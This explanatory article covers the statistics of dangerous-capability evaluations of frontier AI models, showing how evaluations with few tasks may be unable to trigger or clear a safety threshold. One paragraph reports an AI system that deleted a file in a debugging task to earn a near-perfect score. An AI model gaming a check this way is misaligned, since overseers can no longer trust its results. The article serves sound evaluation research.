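# Can a dangerous capability evaluation with few tasks ever trigger its threshold?

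## What does it mean that an evaluation cannot trigger its threshold?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities or guiding a novice through the production of a pathogen. Developers run these tests on frontier models, the most capable models of the day, usually before release. A typical test consists of tasks that the model either passes or fails, such as breaking into a server, finding a flaw in a program, or correcting a laboratory protocol. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, counts a skill as dangerous only if it removes or loosens a real obstacle that now keeps a person or group from doing harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment to someone without centrifuges does not bring that person much closer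 to a weapon. But a cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so the same model may supply most of the missing steps.

The results matter because developers have promised to act on them. A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for severe risks. Its central promise is that the company will put stronger safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of capability. Anthropic (2026) describes its own September 2023 policy this way and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares the policies of twelve companies, most of them set capability thresholds and use evaluation results to check whether a model has crossed them.

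Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how near a model is to such a level, and sets an "alert threshold" meant to give notice before the model gets there. Once a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how far it is from the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and draws up a response plan. Most such plans centre on protecting the model's weights from theft and restricting what users can do with the model. Thresholds of this kind do sometimes trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards.

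### Why the task lists are short

Most of the problems described below would not affect an evaluation with thousands of questions. But the evaluations that most closely resemble real harm are rarely that long, and many have four to a few dozen tasks.

One reason is that some tests take a lot of resources and time. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, contrasts automated question sets, which run quickly but often give limited insight, with tests that need specialists. These include uplift trials, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. The Forum calls simulations of whole threat scenarios "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run them for every model. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk and found that such studies take so long that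 more powerful models appear before they finish.

The need for secrecy also limits the number of tasks. If a task is in a model's training data, a pass may reflect memory and not skill. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, therefore advise evaluators to write new tasks or to disguise old ones so thoroughly that solving the task would be easier than recognising it. This takes expertise, and any task that leaks has to be replaced. Adding low-quality questions does not help much, since Gekker and colleagues regard many poor tasks as no more informative than a single good one. Even testers willing to use public tasks can run short. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), an exercise on data leakage, fraud and cybersecurity, found few suitable ones, and the testers had to adapt what existed and write some of the tools from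 scratch.

### Four tasks and a silent alarm

Suppose a developer has four hacking tasks and lets the model make one attempt, or run, at each. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The developer sets its threshold at a 50% success rate. Its decision rule, the written procedure that turns a result into action, is to raise the alarm only if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the model's true success rate is above 50%.

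The true success rate is the share of tasks of this kind that the model would pass if the developer could give it any number of them. Four tasks are only a sample, and a mediocre model may score well on them by luck. A significance test guards against this.

The developer starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may lead them to reject. In this case, the assumption is that the model's true success rate is 50% or lower. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as high as the one observed. The developer sets a significance level in advance, which is the highest p-value at which they will reject the null hypothesis. The results that lead to rejection make up the rejection region. Under this rule, those results also trigger the threshold, so the rejection region is the trigger region.

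Four tasks have five possible outcomes, from zero passes to four. To calculate the p-value of each, the developer assumes the true pass rate is exactly 50%, because that is the highest rate the null hypothesis allows and so makes high scores most likely. At a true rate of 40%, a perfect score would occur only 2.6% of the time, but the developer cannot assume the rate is that low. At 50%, each task is like a fair coin toss, so the sixteen possible sequences of passes and failures are equally likely.

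| Tasks passed | Chance of exactly this result | p-value: chance of this many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 100% |
| 1 | 4/16 | 93.75% |
| 2 | 6/16 | 68.75% |
| 3 | 4/16 | 31.25% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 6.25% |

A perfect score has the smallest p-value in the table, 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, which is still above 0.05, so the trigger region is empty. A model that passes every task gets the same verdict as one that fails every task, "not shown to exceed the threshold", and the developer could have known this before running the evaluation. Even a model that could pass every possible task of this kind would not trigger the threshold.

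Someone who reads in a safety report that the evaluation found no significant evidence of a dangerous capability will naturally take some comfort from it, but an evaluation that cannot trigger its threshold gives no grounds for comfort. The score does contain information about the model, which the decision rule discards. A model that never fails is sixteen times as likely to produce four passes as a model with a 50% success rate, so an expert who saw the raw result would have good reason to worry.

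Four tasks can still be useful, because the fault lies in the combination of the tasks, the threshold and the rule. If the developer had agreed to act whenever the model passed more than half the tasks, without requiring statistical confidence, three passes would have been enough. The result would also differ if the developer had to act unless it could show that the model was below the threshold. Developers sometimes take a similar approach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported in August that OpenAI was pausing work because it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities, some weeks before the company concluded that Astra had them. Anthropic says it also put the safeguards in place when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold.

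*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) includes a theorem that if a kind of harm is rare enough, no test within a fixed budget can provide informative evidence of safety, even if it finds no harm. The four-task evaluation has the opposite problem, because even success on all four dangerous tasks does not count as evidence of danger.

Multiplying four 0.5s together is valid only if the tasks are independent pass-or-fail trials with the same underlying success rate. The later calculations also assume this until stated otherwise. Real tasks differ in difficulty and often overlap. If all four depended on the same trick, and the model had an even chance of knowing it, the probability of a perfect score would be 50% instead of 6.25%.

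### Fisher's tea

The statistician Ronald Fisher set out this idea in *The Design of Experiments* (1935), in the chapter that introduced the null hypothesis. In that chapter, reprinted as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), he imagines a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter gives her eight cups in random order, four of each kind. She knows there are four of each and has to sort them into the two groups.

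There are 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 = 1,680 ways to pick four of eight cups one after another. Each set of four can be picked in 24 different orders, so there are 70 distinct sets. A person who tastes no difference has a 1 in 70 chance, or about 1.4%, of picking the right set, so a perfect sorting is significant at the customary 5% level.

Fisher wanted the experimenter to forecast every possible result in advance and decide what each would mean. Doing so exposes the defect in a smaller experiment. With three cups of each kind, there are only 20 ways to choose, so the woman has a 1 in 20 chance of sorting the cups perfectly by luck. If the experimenter ignores results with probabilities as high as 1 in 20, even a perfect sorting won't count as evidence, however fine her palate. Fisher thought it obvious that "an experiment would be useless of which no possible result would satisfy [the experimenter]".

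The six-cup case is borderline because 1 in 20 is exactly 5%. Fisher's experimenter disregards a result at that level, but many modern rules reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is 5% or less, and a perfect sorting of six cups would just succeed under those rules. A developer who writes "below 5%" and one who writes "at most 5%" can therefore end up with different trigger regions from the same data. The wording makes no difference for the four hacking tasks, since 6.25% is too high on either reading.

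Fisher also considered a version in which the experimenter tosses a coin for each cup, so the woman no longer knows how many there are of each kind. Her chance of guessing all eight correctly is then 1 in 256. The arithmetic is the same as for pass-or-fail tasks with a threshold of 50%. With four cups, the chance would be 1 in 16, the same as in the four-task evaluation.

### Two faults that are easy to confuse with it

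A rule that can never trigger differs from a rule that can trigger but rarely would. The original eight-cup experiment has the second, milder problem. If the woman misplaces one cup of each kind, she fails, because guessing would do at least as well in 17 cases out of 70, or 24%. She could fairly object, as Fisher imagines, that she claimed only to be right more often than not. It is possible to pass this test, but someone with a real but imperfect ability will often fail. Fisher's remedy was a larger test. With twelve cups, six of each kind, guessing produces a perfect sorting in 1 case out of 924 and a single mistaken pair in another 36. Together these make up 4% of cases, so the woman can misplace one cup of each kind and still pass.

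Statisticians call the probability that a test triggers, given some true level of ability, its power. People confuse low power with an empty trigger region, where no possible score triggers the test, because either can explain why a test didn't trigger. The number of tasks, the threshold and the significance level determine whether a rule like the developer's can trigger at all, so anyone can check this by hand before any tasks are written. To judge power, the developer must also assume how good a dangerous model would be. The agentic testing exercise, with 156 tasks for each model and language, reported that its sample made statistically significant findings difficult. This is a problem of weak evidence, since an extreme enough score on 156 tasks would be significant under any ordinary test.

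A rule may also trigger easily but for the wrong reason. In Fisher's example, if all the cups with the milk in first were sweetened and the others were not, the woman could separate the two groups by the sugar alone. She would only have to guess which group was which, so her chance of a perfect sorting would be 35 in 70 instead of 1 in 70. The experimenter would still calculate the chance as 1 in 70 and would mistake a perfect sorting for strong evidence that she could taste how the tea was made.

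Gekker and colleagues describe several AI tests in which success need not show the ability being tested. In one challenge, the model had to extract a hidden piece of text from a file. It submitted the right text without opening the file, evidently because the challenge had been in its training data. In a debugging task that rewarded output matching the contents of a certain file, an AI system deleted the file, returned nothing, and received a nearly perfect score. Some evaluators have borrowed tasks from CSAW, a cybersecurity competition, although some of its challenges have little to do with attacking computers. One asks for a route through a maze. Adding more tasks of the same sort could make such results more statistically significant, but it would not make them more relevant to the ability being tested.

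## How many tasks are needed before any result can trigger?

With five tasks instead of four, a perfect score would have triggered the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 50% passes all five with probability 0.5⁵ = 3.1%, which is below the 5% significance level.

The same calculation works for any evaluation that measures one model against a fixed threshold. If the evaluation has n pass-or-fail tasks and a threshold pass rate of p₀, a model exactly at the threshold passes every task with probability p₀ⁿ. This is the smallest p-value the evaluation can produce, because the p-value of any lower score adds the probabilities of other outcomes to p₀ⁿ. The trigger region is therefore empty exactly when p₀ⁿ is greater than the significance level α (alpha).

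Solving for n gives a minimum of ln α / ln p₀ tasks, rounded up. With a 90% threshold and a 5% significance level, this is −2.996 / −0.1054 = 28.4, so the developer needs 29 tasks. With 28, even a perfect score has a p-value of 5.2%.

| Threshold | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 5%, two-sided | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 70% | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| 80% | 11 | 14 | 17 | 21 |
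| 90% | 22 | 29 | 36 | 44 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 72 | 90 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 368 | 459 |

The minimum number of tasks depends much more on the threshold than on the significance level. At high thresholds and a 5% significance level, the minimum is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate that the threshold allows, so halving that rate from 10% to 5% doubles the minimum. Moving from a 5% to a 1% significance level raises the minimum by only about half.

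A two-sided test checks whether the success rate is above or below the threshold, and it usually splits α equally between the two directions. With α at 5%, the developer needs a p-value of 2.5% or less on the high side. If only high scores should trigger the threshold, the half of α assigned to low scores is wasted.

These minimums guarantee only that a perfect score will trigger. With a 90% threshold and 29 tasks, a single failure keeps the alarm silent, and the developer needs 46 tasks before the model can fail one and still trigger it. (If the developer must instead show that the model is below the threshold, the outcome that matters is a score of zero, and (1 − p₀)ⁿ takes the place of p₀ⁿ.)

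Ferrer-i-Cancho and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019), in *Anti dependency distance minimization in short sequences*, derived the same formula to test whether some languages place grammatically linked words further apart than chance would. In a three-word sentence, a random order produces the longer arrangement two times in three, so p₀ is 2/3 and a language needs at least eight such sentences for a significant result. In the largest collection they used, 73 languages had some three-word sentences, but nine of them had too few for any word order to give a significant result.

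Engineers have long used 59 as a sample size. By the "success run theorem" of reliability engineering, if 59 sampled items all work, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of all the items do (Jose, 2023). Nuclear safety analysts run a computer simulation of a plant 59 times with random inputs and take the worst result. They can then be 95% confident that at least 95% of all possible results would be no worse (*Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, 2013). This method goes back to a 1941 paper by Wilks, and the German nuclear safety institute introduced it to nuclear safety in the early 1990s (*Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization*, 2019).

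*Doomed from the Start* (2026) applies the same formula to a system that stops an AI agent's attempt early when the attempt looks likely to fail. To certify that the system spares at least 95% of the attempts that would have succeeded, a tester needs at least 59 successful attempts. A tester with fewer can collect more data, accept a lower target, or make no claim.

### The same limit as a confidence bound

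Many developers report a confidence interval instead of a p-value, and some rules trigger only if the whole interval lies above the threshold. Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, give the standard exact interval for a proportion and charts for choosing a sample size. Their lower bound is the success rate at which the observed score would be only just significant. It lies above the threshold exactly when the significance test rejects, so a rule that can't trigger with one method can't trigger with the other.

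After a perfect score the bound is easy to calculate. It is the rate L for which Lⁿ = α, so L = α^(1/n).

| Tasks, all passed | One-sided 95% lower bound | Lower end of a two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

Each bound is also the highest threshold that an evaluation of that size can trigger. Even if the model solves every task, an evaluation with ten tasks can't trigger an 80% threshold, and one with twenty can't trigger a 90% threshold.

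The last column applies to anyone who checks whether the lower end of the usual two-sided 95% interval is above the threshold. This is a test at the 2.5% level, which is easy to miss. Agresti and Gottard (2006), in *Reducing Conservatism of Exact Small-Sample Methods of Inference for Discrete Data*, point out that with five trials this interval contains 50% for every possible score. If a developer added a fifth task so that the evaluation could trigger, and then used this interval, there would still be no score that triggers a 50% threshold.

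*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, passes an agent if the lower bound on its success rate reaches a required level. The proof that this rule is sound uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval. With a required level of 90% and α = 5%, an agent needs at least 36 trials to pass, compared with 29 under a one-sided bound. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which certifies the reliability of groups of agents, explicitly covers the case where no score is high enough for certification. Its proof then sets the required number of successes at n + 1, one more than the number of trials.

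Exact intervals of this kind are common in AI testing. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of AI agent safety, used them because the MLCommons AI Safety Benchmark's reporting protocol does. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes them as often wider than necessary. Other methods give different bounds, which can change whether a small evaluation triggers its threshold.

### Ten evaluations instead of one

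A developer who runs many evaluations is more likely to get a false alarm. If ten independent evaluations each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, so each of the ten uses a significance level of 0.5%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the evaluations aren't independent.

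This raises the minimum number of tasks for a 50% threshold from 5 to 8, since 0.5⁷ is 0.8% and 0.5⁸ is 0.4%. The minimum rises from 29 to 51 for a 90% threshold, and from 59 to 104 for a 95% threshold. Doubling the number of tests adds only one task per evaluation to the minimum for a 50% threshold, and six or seven for a 90% threshold.

Still, the correction can prevent every evaluation in a set from triggering, even if each could trigger on its own. Suppose there are ten evaluations, each with five tasks and a 50% threshold, and a model passes all fifty tasks. The p-value in each evaluation is 3.1%, above the corrected cutoff of 0.5%, so none triggers. Yet if the model's true success rate were 50% throughout, the chance of passing all fifty tasks would be less than one in a quadrillion.

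Larger studies can still find significant results after correcting for multiple comparisons. *Mind the GAP* made 18 comparisons, so it used a significance level of 0.28%, and 16 of the 18 were significant at that level. It had about 84 observations per group even when its analysis kept only one run of each test configuration.

Less strict corrections exist, but they don't help much here. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with α/10, the next smallest with α/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This can matter a great deal for the later tests. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the largest p-value among seven candidate rules was 4.0%. That rule passed under Holm's method, where the threshold had risen to 5% by then, but failed under Bonferroni, where the threshold was 0.7% for every rule. But both methods apply the same threshold to the smallest p-value, so a policy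 that responds to any single trigger gets the same result from either. In the example of the fifty passes, Holm's method stops at its first step.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends another correction, Šidák's, for sets of confidence intervals from fewer than 100 data points. With ten tests, each test's significance level is 0.51% instead of 0.50%. That lowers the minimum for a 95% threshold from 104 tasks to 103 and leaves the other minimums unchanged.

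A better remedy is to decide in advance which combinations of results will trigger the threshold. With ten independent five-task evaluations, the rule could require at least two perfect scores. If every true success rate were 50%, this would happen 3.7% of the time, which is within the 5% limit. The model with fifty passes would meet this rule, and the developer would learn that at least one of the success rates is above 50%, though not which. Ristl, Xi and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints*, use a computer search to find the best sets of such combinations (joint rejection regions) for small clinical trials with several yes-or-no outcomes. They note that exact tests are already conservative with so little data and that Bonferroni makes them more so.

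### "All of these" and "any of these"

If a test can't reject its null hypothesis whatever the data, its effect depends on how the policy combines it with other tests. Suppose a developer uses 30 tasks to evaluate whether a model can find software vulnerabilities and 4 tasks to evaluate whether it can carry out complete cyberattacks, with a 50% threshold for each evaluation.

If the policy requires both evaluations to be significant before anyone acts, it can never trigger, because the four-task evaluation never rejects at the 5% level. Even thirty passes out of thirty on the other evaluation make no difference. Statisticians call a rule that requires both tests to reject an intersection-union test. *Familial inference* (2022) credits the name to Berger (1982), and its opposite, the union-intersection test, to Roy (1953).

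*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify combines both kinds of rule to decide whether to release a product change. At least one measure that the change is meant to improve, such as minutes of music played, must rise significantly. Every protected measure, such as minutes of podcasts played, must also pass a test showing that it has not fallen by more than a set margin. The first requirement needs a correction to α because each extra measure adds another chance of a false success. The second needs no such correction, but the company must plan for more power because every protected measure has to pass. The chance that all the tests reject can't be higher than the chance that the weakest one does, so it is zero if any of them is a dead test, which can never reject.

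*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) goes further and says that researchers may raise α for the individual tests when all must be significant, to make up for the loss of power. At a 10% level, four passes out of four would be significant and the developer's policy could trigger, but the risk of a false alarm would be higher. If the model is excellent at finding vulnerabilities but has a true success rate of exactly 50% on complete attacks, the policy will wrongly trigger up to 6.25% of the time.

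A policy that acts when either evaluation is significant has a problem that is harder to notice, because the 30-task evaluation can trigger and so the policy appears to work. But a model that is mediocre at finding vulnerabilities will not trigger the policy even if it completes every attack in the four-task evaluation. The policy therefore doesn't cover complete attacks, which may be the main concern.

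An evaluation that can't trigger can also make it harder for another one to trigger. A Bonferroni correction for two tests gives each a level of 2.5%, so half of the allowed false alarm rate goes to the four-task evaluation, which can't produce a false alarm. The model must then find 21 of the 30 vulnerabilities to trigger the other evaluation. Without the four-task evaluation, it would need to find only 20.

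In 1990 the statistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving such tests out of the count. *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data* (Zhu and Guo, 2017) describes the procedure. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it counts the tests whose smallest attainable p-value is at most α/k. It stops at the first k for which the count is no larger than k, and uses α/k as the level for every test. In the example, only the 30-task evaluation can reach 5%, so k is 1 and that evaluation gets the full 5%. *Statistically Significant Pattern Mining with Ordinal Utility* (2020) calls the excluded hypotheses "untestable". *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions* (2014) calls the screening "Step 0" because it needs only the design, so researchers could do it before collecting data.

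Tarone's procedure has an odd flaw in that a result can trigger at a stricter significance level but not at a looser one. Suppose two evaluations have 14 and 5 tasks, both with a 50% threshold, and the model passes 11 of the 14, for a p-value of 2.9%. At α = 5%, both evaluations could produce a significant result, so the procedure tests each at 2.5% and the 11 passes don't trigger. At α = 3%, the five-task evaluation drops out because its best possible p-value is 3.1%. The 14-task evaluation then gets the whole 3%, and the same 11 passes trigger. Zhu and Guo's version avoids this by using all of each evaluation's attainable p-values instead of only the smallest, so the 11 passes trigger at 5% too.

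These procedures stop the four-task evaluation from weakening the others, but it still can't trigger. A developer who wants an alarm for complete attacks needs a fifth task or a different rule. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), which defends the Bonferroni correction for product experiments, makes the related argument that the correction should count only tests that can lead to a decision to release. Most experiments therefore need just a mild correction.

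### The unused part of the 5%

An exact test uses the true probabilities of the possible scores, but its false-alarm rate is usually not exactly α. With five tasks and a 50% threshold, a perfect score gives a p-value of 3.1% and four passes give 18.75%. No score gives a p-value between these, so a nominal 5% test has an actual false-alarm rate of 3.1%. The actual rate is zero for the four-task evaluation.

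More tasks can make this worse. With seven tasks, the real rate falls to 0.8%. Six passes out of seven have a p-value of 6.25%, so the model must still pass every task, and passing all seven is harder than passing all five. Eight is the smallest number of tasks at which the model can fail one and still trigger the threshold, and the real rate is then 3.5%. Agresti and Gottard plotted the real rate for up to 200 trials and found that it remained below 5% even for moderately large samples.

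Some statisticians accept this because an exact method never exceeds its stated error rate. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals for this reason. Others think the guarantee does not justify this when there are few possible outcomes. Agresti (2001) considers adjustments such as the mid-p value sensible for such data.

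The mid-p value is half the probability of the observed score plus the full probability of any more extreme score. After four passes out of four, it is 3.1% instead of 6.25%, so the four-task evaluation can trigger. A perfect score on n tasks has a mid-p value of p₀ⁿ/2, so the minimum number of tasks at a 5% level is the same as for an ordinary exact test at 10%. For a 90% threshold, that is 22 tasks instead of 29.

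The objection to mid-p values is that they no longer guarantee the 5% limit. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) explains that a mid-p value is not a valid p-value when the data are discrete. The four-task rule would have a false-alarm rate of 6.25%, and the 22-task rule would have a rate of 9.8%, almost twice the stated level. In a genetics example in *Multiple Test Functions and Adjusted p-Values for Test Statistics with Discrete Distributions*, mid-p values identified 153 genes, 13 more than a method that kept to the error limit. Agresti and Gottard still favour mid-p values because the error rate averages out close to the nominal one over many studies. That is less reassuring for a developer with a single evaluation, who can calculate the actual rate for that design and may find that it is 9.8%. But the error is a false alarm, and a developer may well prefer a somewhat higher risk of unnecessary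 safeguards to a threshold that can't trigger. The developer has to decide whether to use mid-p values before seeing the results, because with four tasks that decision determines whether a perfect score triggers the threshold.

A randomised test keeps the rate at exactly 5% for any number of tasks by using a random draw to decide whether some results trigger the threshold. After four passes out of four, the developer would trigger the threshold with probability 0.05/0.0625, or 80%. With a single task and a 50% threshold, a pass would trigger with probability 10%. Geyer and Meeden (2005), in *Fuzzy and Randomized Confidence Intervals and P-Values*, note that the optimal tests for this kind of data are randomised.

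Hardly anyone uses randomised tests. Two developers with identical results could reach opposite decisions, and a model that never fails a task would still fail to trigger the four-task alarm one time in five. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) adds that anyone who repeats the draw will almost certainly get a different p-value. A developer who disliked the outcome could be tempted to draw again. The statistician W. L. Stevens, who proposed randomised intervals for proportions in 1950, expected most people to find the added element of chance "repugnant". Agresti and Gottard write that nobody now seriously considers such tests for practical work, and Ristl and colleagues rule them out because clinical trials don't accept them.

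Geyer and Meeden propose instead leaving out the random draw and reporting the full range of p-values it could have produced, which they call a fuzzy p-value. For four passes out of four, the range is 0 to 6.25%, and four-fifths of it lies below 5%. This is more informative than "not significant", but the developer still has to decide whether to put the safeguards in place.

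## What changes when the model must be shown to be safe?

In the examples so far, the developer acts only if the results show that the model is above the threshold. A more cautious policy reverses the burden of proof, so the developer applies the safeguards unless the results show that the model is below the threshold. The null hypothesis is now that the model's true success rate is at or above the threshold. The developer can reject it only if the score is low enough, and the scores that are low enough make up the clearance region.

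The most reassuring outcome is zero passes. A model exactly at the threshold p₀ fails each task with probability 1 − p₀, so it fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If this is greater than the significance level α, no score can clear the model. With a 20% threshold and 13 tasks, a model at the threshold would fail every task 5.5% of the time, so even a score of zero isn't enough at the 5% level. With 14 tasks the probability falls to 4.4%, and a score of zero clears the model.

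| Threshold | Fewest tasks for a perfect score to trigger (α = 5%) | Fewest tasks for a score of zero to clear (α = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 299 |
| 5% | 1 | 59 |
| 10% | 2 | 29 |
| 20% | 2 | 14 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 14 | 2 |
| 90% | 29 | 2 |

(At a 5% threshold, a single pass has a p-value of exactly 5%, so it triggers only if the rule says "at most 5%".)

A low threshold is easy to trigger, but it is hard to show that a model falls below it. Low thresholds can still matter a lot, because someone who misuses a model can try again. If a model succeeds at an attack 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

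The minimums also assume that the model passes no tasks. If it passes one, even by luck, the developer needs 22 tasks instead of 14 to clear it for a 20% threshold, and 93 instead of 59 for a 5% threshold.

### The rule of three

Doctors face the same problem when a treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gave them a shortcut known as the rule of three. If none of n patients has had a certain complication, a doctor can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most 3/n.

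*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains where the 3 comes from. If none of n patients has a complication, the highest complication rate still compatible with that result is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When n is large, p is close to (−ln 0.05)/n, which is 2.996/n.

| Tasks, none passed | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
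|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 75% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |

The shortcut always gives a higher figure than the exact formula, and the difference is large when there are only a handful of tasks. A developer with fewer than about 20 tasks should use the exact formula. The exact bound is also the lowest threshold at which an evaluation of that size can clear a model. A model that fails all ten tasks in an evaluation can be cleared at a 30% threshold but not at 20%.

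Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. Eypasch thought it premature, perhaps irresponsible, to recommend such an operation as the method of choice based on a single study.

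The bound is a worst case, so it is a poor estimate of the model's success rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement for side effects that no trial participant had, and adds that it can make some of them look more common than they are. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with other knowledge about the risk. If a model fails all four tasks and the developer enters 53% as its success rate in a risk assessment, most of that figure comes from having so few tasks.

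### When the written default decides the outcome

The four-task evaluation with a 50% threshold can't prove a model safe, just as it can't prove one dangerous, because a score of zero has the same p-value, 6.25%, as a perfect score. If the policy is to add safeguards only when a model has been proved dangerous, even a model that passes all four tasks is released without them. If the policy is to add safeguards unless a model has been proved safe, even a model that fails all four gets them. Running the tasks can't change whether the model gets safeguards, because the policy's default already determines that.

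Few designs are unable to show either that a model is above the threshold or that it is below it. At a 5% significance level for each direction, this happens with three tasks only if the threshold is between about 37% and 63%, and with four tasks only if it is between about 47% and 53%. With five or more tasks, it can't happen at any threshold.

Many evaluations can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it is above. Whether this matters depends on what the developer must do when the result is unclear. With ten tasks, even a perfect score can't show that a model is above an 80% threshold, but five or fewer passes do show that it is below. If the developer must add safeguards unless the model is clearly below the threshold, the evaluation still works, because six or more passes lead to safeguards. But no score on the same ten tasks leads to safeguards if the model must first be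 shown to be above the threshold.

The default also affects how many tasks a developer wants to run. Running few tasks makes a company less likely to have to delay a release if it only has to act once danger is proven. If it has to prove safety instead, it will want more tasks, because too few can't show that even a harmless model is safe.

Both defaults have drawbacks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call the choice an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Early safeguards may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a developer who waits for clear evidence may neglect some risks altogether.

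Under a three-way rule, the developer runs both tests and reports "trigger", "clear" or, if the data haven't settled the question, "cannot rule out". The verdicts below use a 20% threshold and a 5% level for each test.

| Tasks | Passes that clear the model | Passes that give "cannot rule out" | Passes that trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 0–2 | 3–4 |
| 10 | none | 0–4 | 5–10 |
| 14 | 0 | 1–5 | 6–14 |
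| 30 | 0–2 | 3–10 | 11–30 |
| 100 | 0–13 | 14–27 | 28–100 |

Anyone who reads such a table before the evaluation can see that four or ten tasks will never clear a model at this threshold. The two tests don't need a Bonferroni correction, because a false clearance is possible only if the model's true rate is above the threshold, and a false alarm only if it is below. The chance of an error is therefore at most 5% in either case.

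Unless the policy attaches a consequence to the middle verdict, the developer will probably do whatever it would have done without the evaluation, which restores the old default. But a separate verdict allows other responses, such as writing more tasks or running an uplift trial. It also prevents a company from presenting an inconclusive test as a reassuring one. Some developers already report this verdict. According to Bengio and colleagues, several say that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some say the same of cyberattacks. They add that current tests in general can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

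### How much a clean result proves

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, treats the question in its title as a hypothesis test. They observe that evaluators readily produce evidence that a model can do something but rarely produce rigorous evidence that it can't. They use a one-sided exact test of the kind described above to determine when an evaluator may conclude, from the number of successes in a given number of independent trials, that the true success rate is below a safety threshold. They also provide power curves for the test and a sequential version, which checks results as they arrive and stops once they are conclusive. When the capability is truly absent, the sequential version gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average.

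Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then apply these tools to published data. They find that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability are underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims. This is serious for anyone who has relied on those reports, but an underpowered evaluation does not necessarily have an empty clearance region.

The paper also provides corrections for testing several capabilities at once, but whether a developer needs one depends on what it wants to claim. If a company clears a model only when it tests below the threshold on all ten of its evaluations, each test can use the full 5% error rate, because a model with any dangerous capability has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. But if even one test has too few tasks to ever show that a model is below the threshold, the company can never clear a model. If the company instead wants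 to announce separately that each capability is absent, and to keep the chance of any false announcement below 5%, it needs a correction, which raises the minimum number of tasks just as it does for triggering.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur instead calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur studies sets of prompts that try to make a model produce harmful output, so a clean result may mean that the model refuses rather than that it lacks the ability, but the same arithmetic applies to capability evaluations. Suppose one person believes a model produces harmful output in 1% of cases and another believes it does so in 0.5%. A clean result over 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the second person is right, so the odds in favour of the higher rate should fall by a factor of about 14. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%,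 the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

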